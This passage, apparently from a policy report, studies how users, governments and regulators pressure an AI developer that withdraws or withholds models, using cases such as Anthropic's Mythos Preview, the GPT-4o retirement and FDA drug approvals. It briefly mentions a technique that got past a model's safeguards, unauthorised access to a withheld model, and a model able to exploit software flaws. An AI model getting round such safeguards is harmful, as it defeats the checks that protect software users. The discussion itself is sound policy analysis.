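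A joint project could start the same debate if it suddenly cut off members that had given up their own AI programmes in return for access. A withdrawal that treated every member alike would be much less likely to lead them to restart those programmes.

### Why the government relented

Officials publicly gave security reasons for both the order and its end. Lutnick wrote that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control office, told a congressional committee in July that the order was based on an evaluation of the risks. He would neither confirm nor deny a newspaper report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the matter with the White House, but he said the order "wasn't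 based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026).

Anthropic also made concessions. It promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models, along with staff and computing power for testing them. It trained a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests) that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so customers got back a slightly less useful model than the one they had lost.

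The sequence in which access returned is the best evidence that lost benefits mattered. Mythos 5 went back first to organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure in the United States, whose work the open letter had said the order was harming. They got Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, four days before the government freed the safer Fable 5 for everyone else. If officials had cared only about how each model could be misused, they might have freed Fable 5 first. However, officials who ignored the letter could also have chosen this sequence, because a hundred known American organisations are easier to trust than the whole world.

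The original evidence of danger was weak, which probably also helped get the order lifted. If older models could already do what worried the government, keeping Fable 5 off the market prevented very little harm. The users' complaints and the doubts about the danger were both reasons to lift the order, and the public record does not show how much weight officials gave to either. The episode is therefore weak evidence that users could force the return of a model whose danger was well established.

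The government kept its power to intervene. A presidential order of 2 June had already set up a voluntary system under which developers can show new models to the government up to 30 days before release. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his office has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the system. On the day the government partly restored Mythos 5, another developer announced that it was limiting its new models to a few trusted partners at the government's request. Users got one model back after 19 days, but future models may reach them later than they otherwise would have.

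### The retirement of GPT-4o

People can also protest strongly over a model that is no longer the best available. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and retired several older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) noted that users got no advance notice. When they opened an old conversation, ChatGPT switched it to GPT-5.

OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o with what it considered a better model, so most users probably lost little productivity, but many missed GPT-4o's manner. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, in which a user wrote that GPT-4o "wasn't just a tool for me" and had helped with anxiety and depression. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, commented on how attached some people had become to particular models.

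Altman responded to the complaints on Reddit the day after the launch, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within five days. According to *GPT-4o is back in ChatGPT*, he called the abrupt removal "a mistake". The title of Ticong (2025), *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*, indicates that some customers had stopped paying. OpenAI did not restore the model for people with free accounts, who had no subscription to cancel.

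Users' attachment to an unsafe model could make it hard to withdraw. For example, a sole developer might find that a popular model sometimes encourages users' delusions. It might offer a safer replacement that scores higher on every test, but if a million people regard the old model as a friend, better scores will not console them. Those the old model has harmed may be among the most reluctant to lose it. The developer could reduce the protest by giving several months' notice, but some users would then face the danger for longer.

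### Why some decisions changed faster

The three withdrawals lasted between a few days and four weeks.

| | ChatGPT in Italy | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Data protection authority | US Commerce Department | OpenAI |
| How long people had used it | 4 months | 3 days | More than a year |
| Decision first softened | After 28 days | After 14 days, for selected US organisations | After 1 day, with a promise |
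| General access returned | After 28 days | After 19 days | Within 5 days, for paying users only |
| What changed first | Age checks and a right to object | New classifier and more government testing | Nothing |

The reversals were not fastest where people had lost the most useful work. GPT-4o came back fastest, although its users already had a newer model. OpenAI had retired it to simplify its product, not because the model was dangerous. It could reverse that decision without anyone's approval, and only had to run the old model again. Reversals took longer in Italy and the United States because a company first had to satisfy a government that had cited a legal or security problem.

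Fable 5 is a poor test of how people react to losing a system they depend on, because the public had used it for only three days. Few businesses could have reorganised their work around it by then. Italians had used ChatGPT for four months, and some GPT-4o users had talked to it for more than a year. If the government had suspended Fable 5 after a year, it would probably have heard from many people besides security specialists.

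All three episodes were also short. In Italy, interest in VPNs faded within days, perhaps because people had found a way to get access or had stopped caring. Over a year, some users would get used to working without the system. Losses would grow for others, such as a company that had built its main product on the model and could not easily rebuild it. None of the episodes lasted long enough to show which group would have more influence.

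### How rivals affected the outcome

In each case, users could turn to other AI systems, which made the loss smaller. Kreitmeir and Raschky note that Italians could still use GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant that also ran on OpenAI's technology. They also list Google's chatbot Bard, but Bertomeu and colleagues report that Bard did not reach Europe until July 2023. In June 2026, customers could still use Anthropic's older models and its competitors' products.

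When a developer with no rivals withdraws a model, its users may lose more than they would if it had competitors, depending on which other models it keeps available. Suppose a hospital's security team fixes 100 weaknesses a month with the newest model, 80 with an older one and 30 with no AI at all. If only the newest model is withdrawn, the team fixes 20 fewer a month, whether the older model comes from the same developer or a competitor. If every model is withdrawn, it fixes 70 fewer. A sole developer could therefore keep the loss small by offering its previous model, as long as the fault that led to the withdrawal affected only the new one. If the fault came from a training method the developer had used for years, all its models might share it, and users could not switch to a competitor that used a different method.

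Competition also gave the companies a reason to restore service quickly. Bove reports that Anthropic, which investors had valued at $965 billion in May, was racing OpenAI to sell shares to the public. Buyers might have hesitated if the government could switch off the company's products at any time, so Anthropic had a strong motive to agree to extra testing and end the dispute. OpenAI's unhappy subscribers in 2025 could switch to another chatbot, but a sole developer's subscribers would have no comparable alternative.

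Users might find it harder to get a withdrawn model back if no company badly wanted to sell it. Anthropic obtained the evidence against Fable 5, tested other models, published the results and built the new classifier, all within three weeks. The security experts who signed the letter could not have done most of that themselves. If the governments that owned a joint project withdrew its model, the project's staff might not be free to argue against the decision in public.

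Users would also lose their best argument against a ban. Anthropic and its supporters could reply that other companies' models already had the ability that worried the government, so a ban would achieve little. That argument would not apply to a sole developer's most capable model, because withdrawing it would keep a dangerous ability out of people's hands. Users would have to argue that the model's benefits were worth the danger.

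## A model withheld from general release

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to sell it to the public. No other developer has come as close to having a finished system and no rivals. For a few months, Anthropic had an ability its competitors seemed to lack, and it had to decide who could use it. Banks, regulators and governments soon began asking for the model.

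### What Anthropic held back

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model that Anthropic rated far above its earlier models at programming, reasoning and helping with research. Staff began using an early version on 24 February. Anthropic published a technical report on the model with the announcement on 7 April. The *System Card* (2026) attributes the decision to withhold the model largely to its ability to find unknown flaws in widely used software and write programs that exploit them, without human help. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to take complete control of a machine.

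Software companies could use this skill to repair their products, and criminals could use it to break into them. Anthropic therefore gave the model only to organisations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the arrangement, which included up to $100 million of free use.

Anthropic's safety policy did not require it to withhold the model, and the company judged that the risk of a catastrophe from the model remained low. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, said the company had never formally planned to offer this version to everyone, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026).

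Nine days later, ordinary customers got a different new model, which Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) describes as a meaningful improvement on the one they already had. Some people outside the programme accepted the reason for withholding Mythos Preview. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) agreed that the software industry needed time to prepare.

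### How far ahead Anthropic was

Graham told Axios in April that other companies would release models with similar powers in six to 18 months, or between October 2026 and October 2027. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many competitors would have such models within six to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027, which is consistent with Graham's forecast. But Axios also reported on the day of the announcement that OpenAI was already finishing a similar model for selected customers.

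Outside tests suggest that Mythos Preview had a real but fairly small lead over OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend and GPT-5.5 about three, a gap of roughly four months of normal progress. That estimate is very uncertain, because the likely range for Mythos Preview alone was 3 to 13 months. The British government's AI Security Institute also had both models attack simulated company networks. Mythos Preview completed one of the attacks in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, and only Mythos Preview ever completed the second attack.

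Most of this evidence is about exploiting flaws. Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding them, which is what most defenders wanted it for. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program, had reportedly already used several other AI tools on it, and Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw that those tools had missed. Its main advantages in this work were fewer false alarms and better judgment about which flaws mattered.

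Anthropic was therefore like a sole developer for only a few months, and in only part of what made the model famous. It also expected competitors to catch up, so it was deciding how to use a short lead. A developer with no rivals could withhold a model for much longer, which would give people more time to organise against the decision.

### Who asked for access

The table lists the main requests and offers in 2026. Some access dates come from plans or press reports, so the organisations may have received the model later.

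| Date | Who wanted or received access | Type | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 initial partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase | Mostly firms | Access at or soon after launch |
| April | American agencies | Government | The National Security Agency was using the model by the end of the month |
| 16 April | British banks | Firms | Anthropic planned access within a week |
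| 21 April to early May | Germany's central bank and European finance ministers | Regulator and governments | No EU government had access by early May |
| May | Japan's three largest banks | Firms, with government involvement | They expected access by the end of the month |
| By early June | The Indian government and Indian technology firms | Government and firms | Press reports named two firms and the national cybersecurity agency as recipients |
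| 2 June | About 150 more organisations in over 15 countries | Mostly firms that run infrastructure or supply software | Access after security checks |
| Late May to September | The European Commission, for the EU's cybersecurity agency | Government | An offer around 1 June and access by 10 September |

The American government wanted the model despite a dispute with Anthropic. In February, President Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to let the military use it without conditions. By mid-April, officials were negotiating to use Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026).

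Once the government had access, it opposed extending it to others. At the end of April, Anthropic wanted to add about 70 organisations, and the White House objected. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* (2026) reports that officials feared misuse and worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many organisations without slowing the government's own work. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), Anthropic denied that computing power was a constraint. Five weeks later, after working with the government, it announced an expansion twice as large as the one the White House had opposed. In a joint project, a member state that already had a model could likewise resist sharing it, and under MacAskill's draft treaty the United States could block any release.

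British banks seem to have asked for access to Mythos on their own behalf. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026), Pip White, who runs Anthropic's business in the region, mentions hearing from British chief executives. The British government could already examine the model because its AI Security Institute was testing it.

In the rest of Europe, most requests for access to the model came from public officials. On 21 April, Joachim Nagel, the president of Germany's central bank, called for all relevant institutions to have access (Bloomberg, *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says*, 2026). His colleague Michael Theurer, who supervises banks, wanted European governments and the European Commission to press either Anthropic or the Trump administration for access. The Miami Herald (2026) reported that finance ministers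 across Europe made similar demands on behalf of their countries' banks and companies.

During meetings in Tokyo with Scott Bessent, the American Treasury secretary, the Japanese banks learned that they would get the model. The Next Web's *Mythos goes to Tokyo* does not explain who first asked for access. Japan's finance minister had also set up a working group of 36 organisations to prepare for risks from such models. India's government and technology firms held talks with American officials about testing the model on critical systems, according to Business Today.

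Anthropic owned the model, but Theurer, the Indian government and perhaps the Japanese banks all treated the American government as a gatekeeper. People who wanted a joint project's model might do the same and lobby whichever member state had the most votes.

The European Commission took longest to get access to Mythos. OpenAI gave it access to a new model in May, while Anthropic turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier then warned that the EU would gain enforcement powers in August and would use them to obtain Mythos if necessary, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Commission officials planned to visit San Francisco on 28 May to ask for the model.

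That weekend, Anthropic told the Commission that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, could join Project Glasswing (Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026)). The two sides still had to agree on how ENISA would keep the model secure (Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*). In mid-June, the American government suspended all foreign access. ENISA began testing the newer Mythos 5 in September, five months after the announcement of Mythos Preview, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

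### What they wanted it for

Almost everyone who asked for access to the model wanted to defend computer systems or to test what it could do. The European finance ministers wanted banks and companies to check their own software for flaws. Theurer gives a stronger warning in *Bundesbank pushes EU to demand access to Anthropic’s Mythos*, arguing that without the model, European banks would be defenceless against a new kind of cyberattack. Epoch AI's evidence suggests that he exaggerated, because models already on sale were good at finding flaws.

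The American government's interest probably went beyond defence. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* mentions June reports that about six Anthropic engineers were helping the National Security Agency with offensive cyber operations.

Nagel also wanted to avoid "competitive distortions", which could arise if a few large American companies had the model and their competitors did not. Like Salvini's complaint when Italy lost ChatGPT, this concern was about competition between users, not between developers.

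None of these requests was mainly about economic growth or scientific discovery, although Mythos Preview was also much better than earlier models at research. This doesn't show that scientists had no use for it, because Anthropic allowed only cybersecurity work, and a laboratory studying cancer had no reason to apply. The announcement was also mostly about software flaws, so a bank could imagine an attack on its own systems, but a chemist would have found little to suggest that the model could save her a month of work.

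The pattern of requests therefore partly reflects what Anthropic offered and what it publicised. If it had announced a promising cancer treatment that came from the model, patients and hospitals would probably have joined the banks in asking for access.

### Whether defenders would hurry a sole developer

Defenders were in a hurry mainly because they expected attackers to get similar models from other developers. Suppose a bank needs nine months with Mythos Preview to find and repair its serious flaws, and another company will release a similar model to everyone in 12 months. If the bank gets access immediately, it finishes three months before that release. If it waits five months for access, as ENISA did, it finishes two months after the release.

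If a sole developer keeps its model secure, attackers cannot get the model until the developer releases it. The bank could start at any time and still be safe, as long as the developer then waited nine months before general release. The bank would want early access for itself but would have good reason to oppose a quick general release. Most of the urgency in the 2026 requests therefore came from rivalry between developers, even though customers and governments made the requests.

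Some of the urgency would remain even if a developer had no rivals, because thieves could take its model. According to The Next Web's report on the White House's objections, a small group in a private online forum gained unauthorized access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. If the same could happen to a sole developer, a bank could not count on having until the release date to fix its systems.

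Cybercrime committed with existing tools also does damage, which Anthropic puts at perhaps $500 billion a year worldwide. If wider access to a new model prevented 1 percent of that, each month of delay would cost about $400 million, whether or not the developer had a close rival.

However, earlier access helps less when defenders cannot keep up with repairs. Project Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about two months, and Anthropic reported in June that checking, reporting and fixing flaws was now slower than finding them. If a software maintainer already has a year of repairs waiting, giving the model to another bank may only make the list longer. A sole developer could reduce the pressure on itself by paying for more repair work before admitting more users.

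### What staged access achieved

Staged access satisfied many of those who complained most loudly. Anthropic expanded from about 50 partners to about 200 in eight weeks, and it offered ENISA a place days after Commission officials were due in San Francisco. It did this without releasing to the public a model that could easily help criminals.

Releasing the model to only some organizations also gave those still waiting a better argument. Theurer could point to a handful of American banks that already had it. After the news about Japan's banks, European governments could complain that an American cabinet member was deciding which allies came first. European officials might have demanded access anyway, and Nagel did so weeks before the Japanese banks received their offer. But nobody could have called for a "level playing field" if Anthropic had kept the model to itself.

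Competition between developers strengthened the Commission's position, because OpenAI's cooperation made Anthropic look unhelpful. A sole developer would not face that comparison. But the Commission could still threaten to use its legal powers, and it would have more reason to do so if it could not get a similar model elsewhere.

A developer could limit complaints by publishing a rule for who gets access first. Anthropic chose its June partners partly by how much damage an attack on their software could do, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A bank that was left out could dispute its ranking, but would find it harder to claim that the developer was favouring Americans. Such a rule would not satisfy a government that wanted the model for its own officials.

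Admitting organisations one at a time could not satisfy everyone who needed the model. Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. If it had continued to add 150 every eight weeks, reaching even 100,000 would have taken about a century.

Anthropic soon made similar abilities more widely available. On 2 June, it wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for general release. A week later, it launched Fable 5, which blocked much cybersecurity work. Blocking a whole area of work is easier than telling a defender's request from an attacker's, which may be why the company could release the model so soon. On 6 October, it let security teams apply for three levels of access to its most capable models.

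The public waited only nine weeks for a restricted version of the model Anthropic had withheld in April. Anthropic wrote that it was working towards general release as quickly as it could, and warned in the same post that competitors might soon release similar models without safeguards. A developer with no competitors would not have had that reason to hurry. It would still have had a long queue of applicants, and releasing a restricted version to the public would have been an obvious way to shorten it.

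### The release pause of November 2026

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had recently stopped releasing new frontier models to the public until it improved its misuse classifiers. The passage appears in Johnson (2026), *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Anthropic had found that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models needed, so it had delayed some launches. It had also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring.

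The release pause, which keeps finished or nearly finished models from customers, is separate from the delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model, although some news reports treated them as one. Amodei announced that the release pause would end when classifiers improved, rather than on a set date.

Investors did not seem worried. Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading earlier that month, rose by about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). One morning's price is weak evidence, since investors may have been reacting to other news or may have taken the pause as a sign that the unreleased models were very good. But the rise does not support the idea that shareholders would immediately punish a developer for waiting.

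Most of the criticism that followed came from people who wanted more caution. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls even Anthropic's best safety practices "woefully inadequate" and objects that the company is still racing to superintelligence. The AI Futures Project wants a slowdown of many years. Before the essay appeared, more than 100 people had protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading to call for a ban on using AI to build more capable AI.

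Neither Nolan nor Johnson quotes a customer or government official asking Anthropic to release the models. This is slight evidence that the pause caused little immediate anger, but both articles came out on the day of the announcement, before most customers could have responded. Officials also had political reasons not to ask for a release. Johnson notes that the pause came less than a month after midterm elections in which many voters had turned against AI and data centres, and that the Democrats' leader in the House of Representatives had promised to make AI regulation a priority.

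Customers had less to complain about during the pause than the European banks had in April. They kept the models they already used and could buy from a competitor if they wanted something newer. When he announced the pause, Amodei also didn't name the delayed models or describe what they could do. In April, by contrast, Anthropic had published detailed examples of Mythos Preview's abilities, so the banks knew what they were missing and why they should worry.

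A developer can therefore reduce demand by revealing less about the model it is withholding. This would be harder for a joint project, because its member governments would expect to know what they had paid for. Secrecy would also make it harder for outsiders to judge whether a delay was justified.

Amodei's essay opens with his early career as a biologist looking for treatments for diseases that had affected his family. He predicts that AI will bring great gains in medicine, science, poverty reduction and quality of life. But these are benefits of AI in general. When he announces the release pause, the drawbacks he mentions are delays to Anthropic's commercial releases and to its own use of the models. He does not say in these passages whether one of the delayed models might help treat a disease.

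Mowshowitz complains that Amodei gives the benefits too much attention. He calls it frustrating that Amodei feels obliged to begin with AI's great potential, and thinks Amodei asserts that everything can turn out well without really arguing for it. If the pause lasted a year and patients and businesses learned what the models could do, they might complain that the benefits were getting too little attention.

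## Studies of drug regulators pressed to approve faster

For decades, patients who believe that someone is holding back a treatment have pressed drug regulators to move faster. In the United States, a company cannot sell a new prescription drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) reviews most new medicines for the European Union. Each agency has no rival in its territory, so it loses no customers by taking its time.

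A regulator can do harm by approving a dangerous drug or by keeping a good one from people who need it. A sole developer with a finished model would face a similar choice. AI developers have withdrawn or delayed only a few releases so far, whereas researchers can compare more than a thousand drug decisions by the FDA alone.

### Victims who are seen and victims who are not

Around 1960, thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer who had refused to approve it, became a national hero. In 1962, Congress gave the agency more power by requiring companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe.

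Critics think the FDA learned to be too careful. *Drug Approvals and Deadly Delays*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market campaign group, quotes a commentary on Kelsey's honours that saw "no credit to be gained for lives saved" by acting quickly. The institute's *Deadly Overcaution* puts the complaint as a question: if a drug will start saving lives tomorrow, how many people died yesterday while the FDA was still reviewing it? At the time, reviews took two to three years.

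People who make this complaint argue that the public sees the victims of a bad drug but not the victims of delay. Parents whose child is injured by a drug usually learn which one was responsible and can sue the company or testify to Congress. Supporters of golden rice, a genetically modified crop, have made a similar complaint about its regulators.

A 1977 essay in the Cato Institute's archive describes critics as divided over whether regulators approved drugs too readily or rejected them too readily, with no obvious way to decide who was right.

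The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has turned the cautious regulator into a mathematical model. In Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, the agency watches trials and tries to work out how dangerous a drug is. The harm it has observed by time t is

X(t) = μt + σz(t)

where μ is the true danger, z(t) is random variation that builds up over time, and σ is the size of that variation. The agency's best estimate of the danger from the trials is X(t)/t, which is typically wrong by about σ/√t. A review therefore has to last four times as long to halve the error, so each extra month teaches the agency less than the one before.

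Carpenter assumes that the agency cares about its reputation for safety and can't easily repair it after a bad approval. Approving a drug also ends the chance to learn more before deciding. The agency therefore waits even after the drug looks good enough, and approves it only when the gain outweighs both the expected damage to its reputation and the value of more information. Organised patients make each month of waiting worse for the agency, so it approves the drug sooner.

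An agency's decision to approve a drug can depend on which deaths it notices. Suppose a drug has a 90 percent chance of being safe, in which case it will save 1,000 lives in its first year, and a 10 percent chance of a hidden fault that will kill 5,000 people in that year. One more year of trials would reveal the fault. Waiting loses an expected 900 lives and prevents an expected 500 deaths, so an agency that counted every death equally would approve the drug now. If it expected to hear about only a tenth of the deaths from delay, it would compare 90 deaths with 500 and wait. If pressure from patients made it count more than about 56 percent of the deaths from delay, it would approve the drug now.

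Pressure from patients would save lives in that example, but it could also cause deaths. If the chance of a fault were 30 percent, waiting would, on average, cause 700 deaths and prevent 1,500. The agency would be right to wait, and would approve the drug too early only if it cared more than twice as much about a death from delay as about a death from the drug.

### Whose drugs the FDA approved faster

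In a July 2002 paper in the *American Journal of Political Science*, Carpenter studied whether the FDA worked faster when the patients waiting for a drug were easy to notice.

According to Harvard Gazette's *Prying the lid off the FDA* (2002), Carpenter found that better organised and more newsworthy patients tended to get quicker decisions. For example, asthma caused more deaths and hospital stays in the United States than arthritis, but the FDA took longer to approve asthma medicines. Carpenter attributes this to politics, since people with arthritis tended to be older, richer and more politically active than people with asthma.

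Medical need also mattered. Drugs for diseases that kept people in hospital longer tended to get faster approval, which Carpenter found reassuring. He rejected the idea that the agency simply favoured drugs with large markets. If it did, he said, it would have approved Viagra 20 to 50 times faster than Gleevec, a breakthrough drug for a rare leukaemia.

Asthma drugs might also be harder to evaluate than arthritis drugs, so comparing the two diseases proves little by itself. Later work better supports the idea that patients influence the agency. *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?* (Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues, 2004) analysed 766 new drugs that companies submitted between 1979 and 2000. Unlike nearly all earlier research, it included drugs that the FDA had not approved. It used duration models to estimate how characteristics of a drug, its maker and the disease affect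 the time to approval.

Large companies got faster approvals, and two factors explained as much as 70 percent of their advantage. The FDA already knew these companies well, and they were often first to offer a drug for a disease whose sufferers wanted one. Carpenter and colleagues also used data on lobbying budgets and other signs of political power to test whether the companies had bought influence, and found no consistent evidence that they had.

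Being first matters because a patient who has one effective drug is less desperate for another. The same might apply to a sole developer's early medical systems. Carpenter and colleagues treat AIDS as the clearest case, but the evidence from it is mixed.

### What AIDS activists asked for

AIDS patients made the harm from slow drug approval hard to ignore. On 11 October 1988, about 1,500 activists from around the country surrounded the FDA's headquarters in Rockville, Maryland. The ACT UP Oral History Project's *Seize Control of the FDA* describes the protest as the first national action of ACT UP, the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power. The crowd, which included people who were dying of AIDS, blocked doors and chanted, "Hey, hey, FDA, how many people have you killed today?" The Competitive Enterprise Institute asked almost the same question.

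ACT UP's demands were more moderate than the chant. WETA's *In 1988, ACT UP Demonstrators Occupied the FDA Headquarters to Demand Action* (2025) lists a shorter approval process for drugs that had proved safe and seemed likely to work, insurance cover for experimental treatments, and a wider range of patients in trials. ACT UP also wanted to end trials in which some patients unknowingly took a placebo. The group said it was not asking the FDA to release drugs without evidence of safety or effectiveness, but "simply asking the FDA to do it quicker".

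Four changes to the rules between 1987 and 1992 gave patients earlier access.

| Year | Change | What it allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | Treatment use | Some seriously ill patients could take unapproved drugs outside a trial |
| 1989 | Parallel track | People with AIDS could get an experimental drug while its trials continued |
| 1992 | Accelerated approval | The FDA could approve a drug on early signs of benefit and ask for proof later |
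| 1992 | User fees | Companies paid for more reviewers, and the FDA accepted deadlines |

ACT UP's influence is clearest in the parallel track, which the group helped design and promoted in its *National AIDS Treatment Research Agenda* (1989). The treatment-use rule came out more than a year before the Rockville protest, so the protest can't have caused it. But by July 1988 the agency had approved only one out of four requests to use that rule for AIDS drugs, which gave activists a reason to ask for more.

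Participants disagree about whether the new drugs would have been approved without the activists. David Kessler, who became FDA commissioner in 1990, suggested at an anniversary event that the agency would have approved them in due time anyway. The activist Peter Staley told POZ, a magazine for people with HIV, that Kessler was "writing the activists out" of the history. The activists also had allies with different motives, including conservative groups that, according to KFF Health News, wanted the FDA to put drugs on the market after only a brief review. In the decade before user fees, a review took about two and a half years on average, and Olson (2002) lists drug companies and other patient groups among those who complained about the wait.

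Even if activists caused only some of these changes, the changes are good evidence that a gatekeeper without a rival can give way to demand. The FDA had no competitor that the protesters in Rockville could turn to instead. AIDS was close to the ideal case for protest, because it was killing thousands of mostly young people who knew their diagnosis and already belonged to a community.

The new rules gave some people treatment sooner but made it harder to learn whether a drug worked. About 16,000 people took the drug ddI through the parallel track. By 1992, trials had shown that it had a modest benefit, sometimes damaged nerves, and in rare cases caused fatal inflammation of the pancreas. *Access Versus Answers*, by the AIDS activist organisation Treatment Action Group, argues that a much larger trial could have provided the same information in six months instead of three years, and made the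 parallel track unnecessary.

Many activists came to want evidence as much as access. In The Nation's *Patient Rights Groups Are Learning the Wrong Lessons From ACT UP*, a veteran of the movement recalls that activists studied trial design and learned from statisticians because access to drugs alone would not save them. Patients waiting for a sole developer's model might likewise support a test that produced useful information about their own treatment, but they would have less reason to support a delay that the developer never explained.

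Carpenter and colleagues write that pressure for AIDS drugs fell considerably after the FDA approved the first one, AZT, in 1987. Until 1992, the agency did take longer to review later AIDS drugs than it had taken to review AZT, although some were arguably better. But the largest protest at the FDA came more than a year after AZT's approval. A first treatment that works poorly may reduce urgency at the agency more than among patients, who are still dying.

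### What deadlines did to the FDA's decisions

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 led to review deadlines in response to complaints about slow reviews. The FDA agreed to finish 90 percent of reviews within 12 months for standard drugs and six months for "priority" drugs, which offered a major advance. After 1997 the standard limit became 10 months. If the agency missed its goals, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees that paid for its staff.

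A drug-review deadline resembles the funding vote that gave the director of the hypothetical joint project ten months to complete an eighteen-month study. An agency that misses a deadline immediately loses money and draws criticism, but a rushed decision may do no visible damage for years. Carpenter said in Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) that investors, financial analysts and patient groups begin to weigh in as a deadline arrives.

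The deadlines changed the timing of the FDA's decisions. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, examined 1,034 drugs that the agency approved between 1950 and 2008. They calculated the monthly chance of approval for drugs still under review. Under the six-month deadline, a priority drug's chance was eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and by the eighth month it had fallen to about a twelfth of the peak. Before the deadlines existed, approval had been unusually unlikely in the sixth month. For standard drugs, the chance peaked in the twelfth month under the original twelve-month deadline and in the tenth month after the deadline moved to ten months.

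It is much less certain whether the hurry made drugs less safe. In the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn compared drugs that the FDA had approved just before a deadline with drugs it had approved at other times. They reported that 14 percent of the drugs approved just before a deadline later left the market for safety reasons or needed a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a label, compared with 3 percent of the others.

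The FDA replied that it could not reproduce the numbers. Janet Woodcock, who ran its drug reviews, said that the agency "won't approve a drug if we're not ready", according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Her deputy Douglas Throckmorton said that the agency approved the vast majority of drugs at or just before a deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. The two sides therefore disagreed even about which drugs belonged in which group.

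Carpenter published a correction in July 2008. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the new figures as 15 percent of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5 percent of 226 others. Carpenter admitted that he and his co-authors had missed four or five black-box warnings, but said the FDA had also missed "a whole bunch" in its own records.

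A few warnings can matter a lot in a sample of this size. The corrected percentages amount to about 13 drugs with safety problems near the deadline and 11 among the others. If the drugs near the deadline had been as safe as the rest, four or five of them would have had problems, so the dispute is about an excess of eight or nine drugs.

Carpenter and colleagues studied the question again in their 2012 paper, using 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. They accounted for the disease, the company's experience, how many earlier drugs treated the same condition and whether a drug had priority status. Approval in the last two months before a deadline was associated with about 3.3 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.9 times the odds of withdrawal for safety reasons. The withdrawal figure is probably imprecise because withdrawals are rare.

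The researchers suspect that the damage happens at the end of a review, when staff should be working out what the label will say and how doctors will manage the risks. If so, the FDA still did the main scientific assessment but had less time to turn the results into clear advice. The researchers also acknowledge that deadlines could do more good than harm by getting useful drugs to people sooner.

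In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli object that Carpenter's study left out obvious alternative explanations and contained several clear data errors. After correcting the data and adding other variables, they found no robust or statistically significant link between deadlines and safety problems. Both sides had a stake in the answer, since Nardinelli was an FDA economist and Carpenter had published the disputed result. The deadlines changed the timing of decisions and probably made some of them worse, but the evidence is too fragile to estimate how many.

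Reviews sped up after 1992 partly for a harmless reason, which was that user fees paid for more reviewers. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) found that reviews became 3.3 months shorter for every 100 additional staff. People who want a sole AI developer to move faster could ask it to hire more safety testers. This would help if the developer lacked people to run tests it already knew it needed, but much less if nobody yet knew how to test for the fault.

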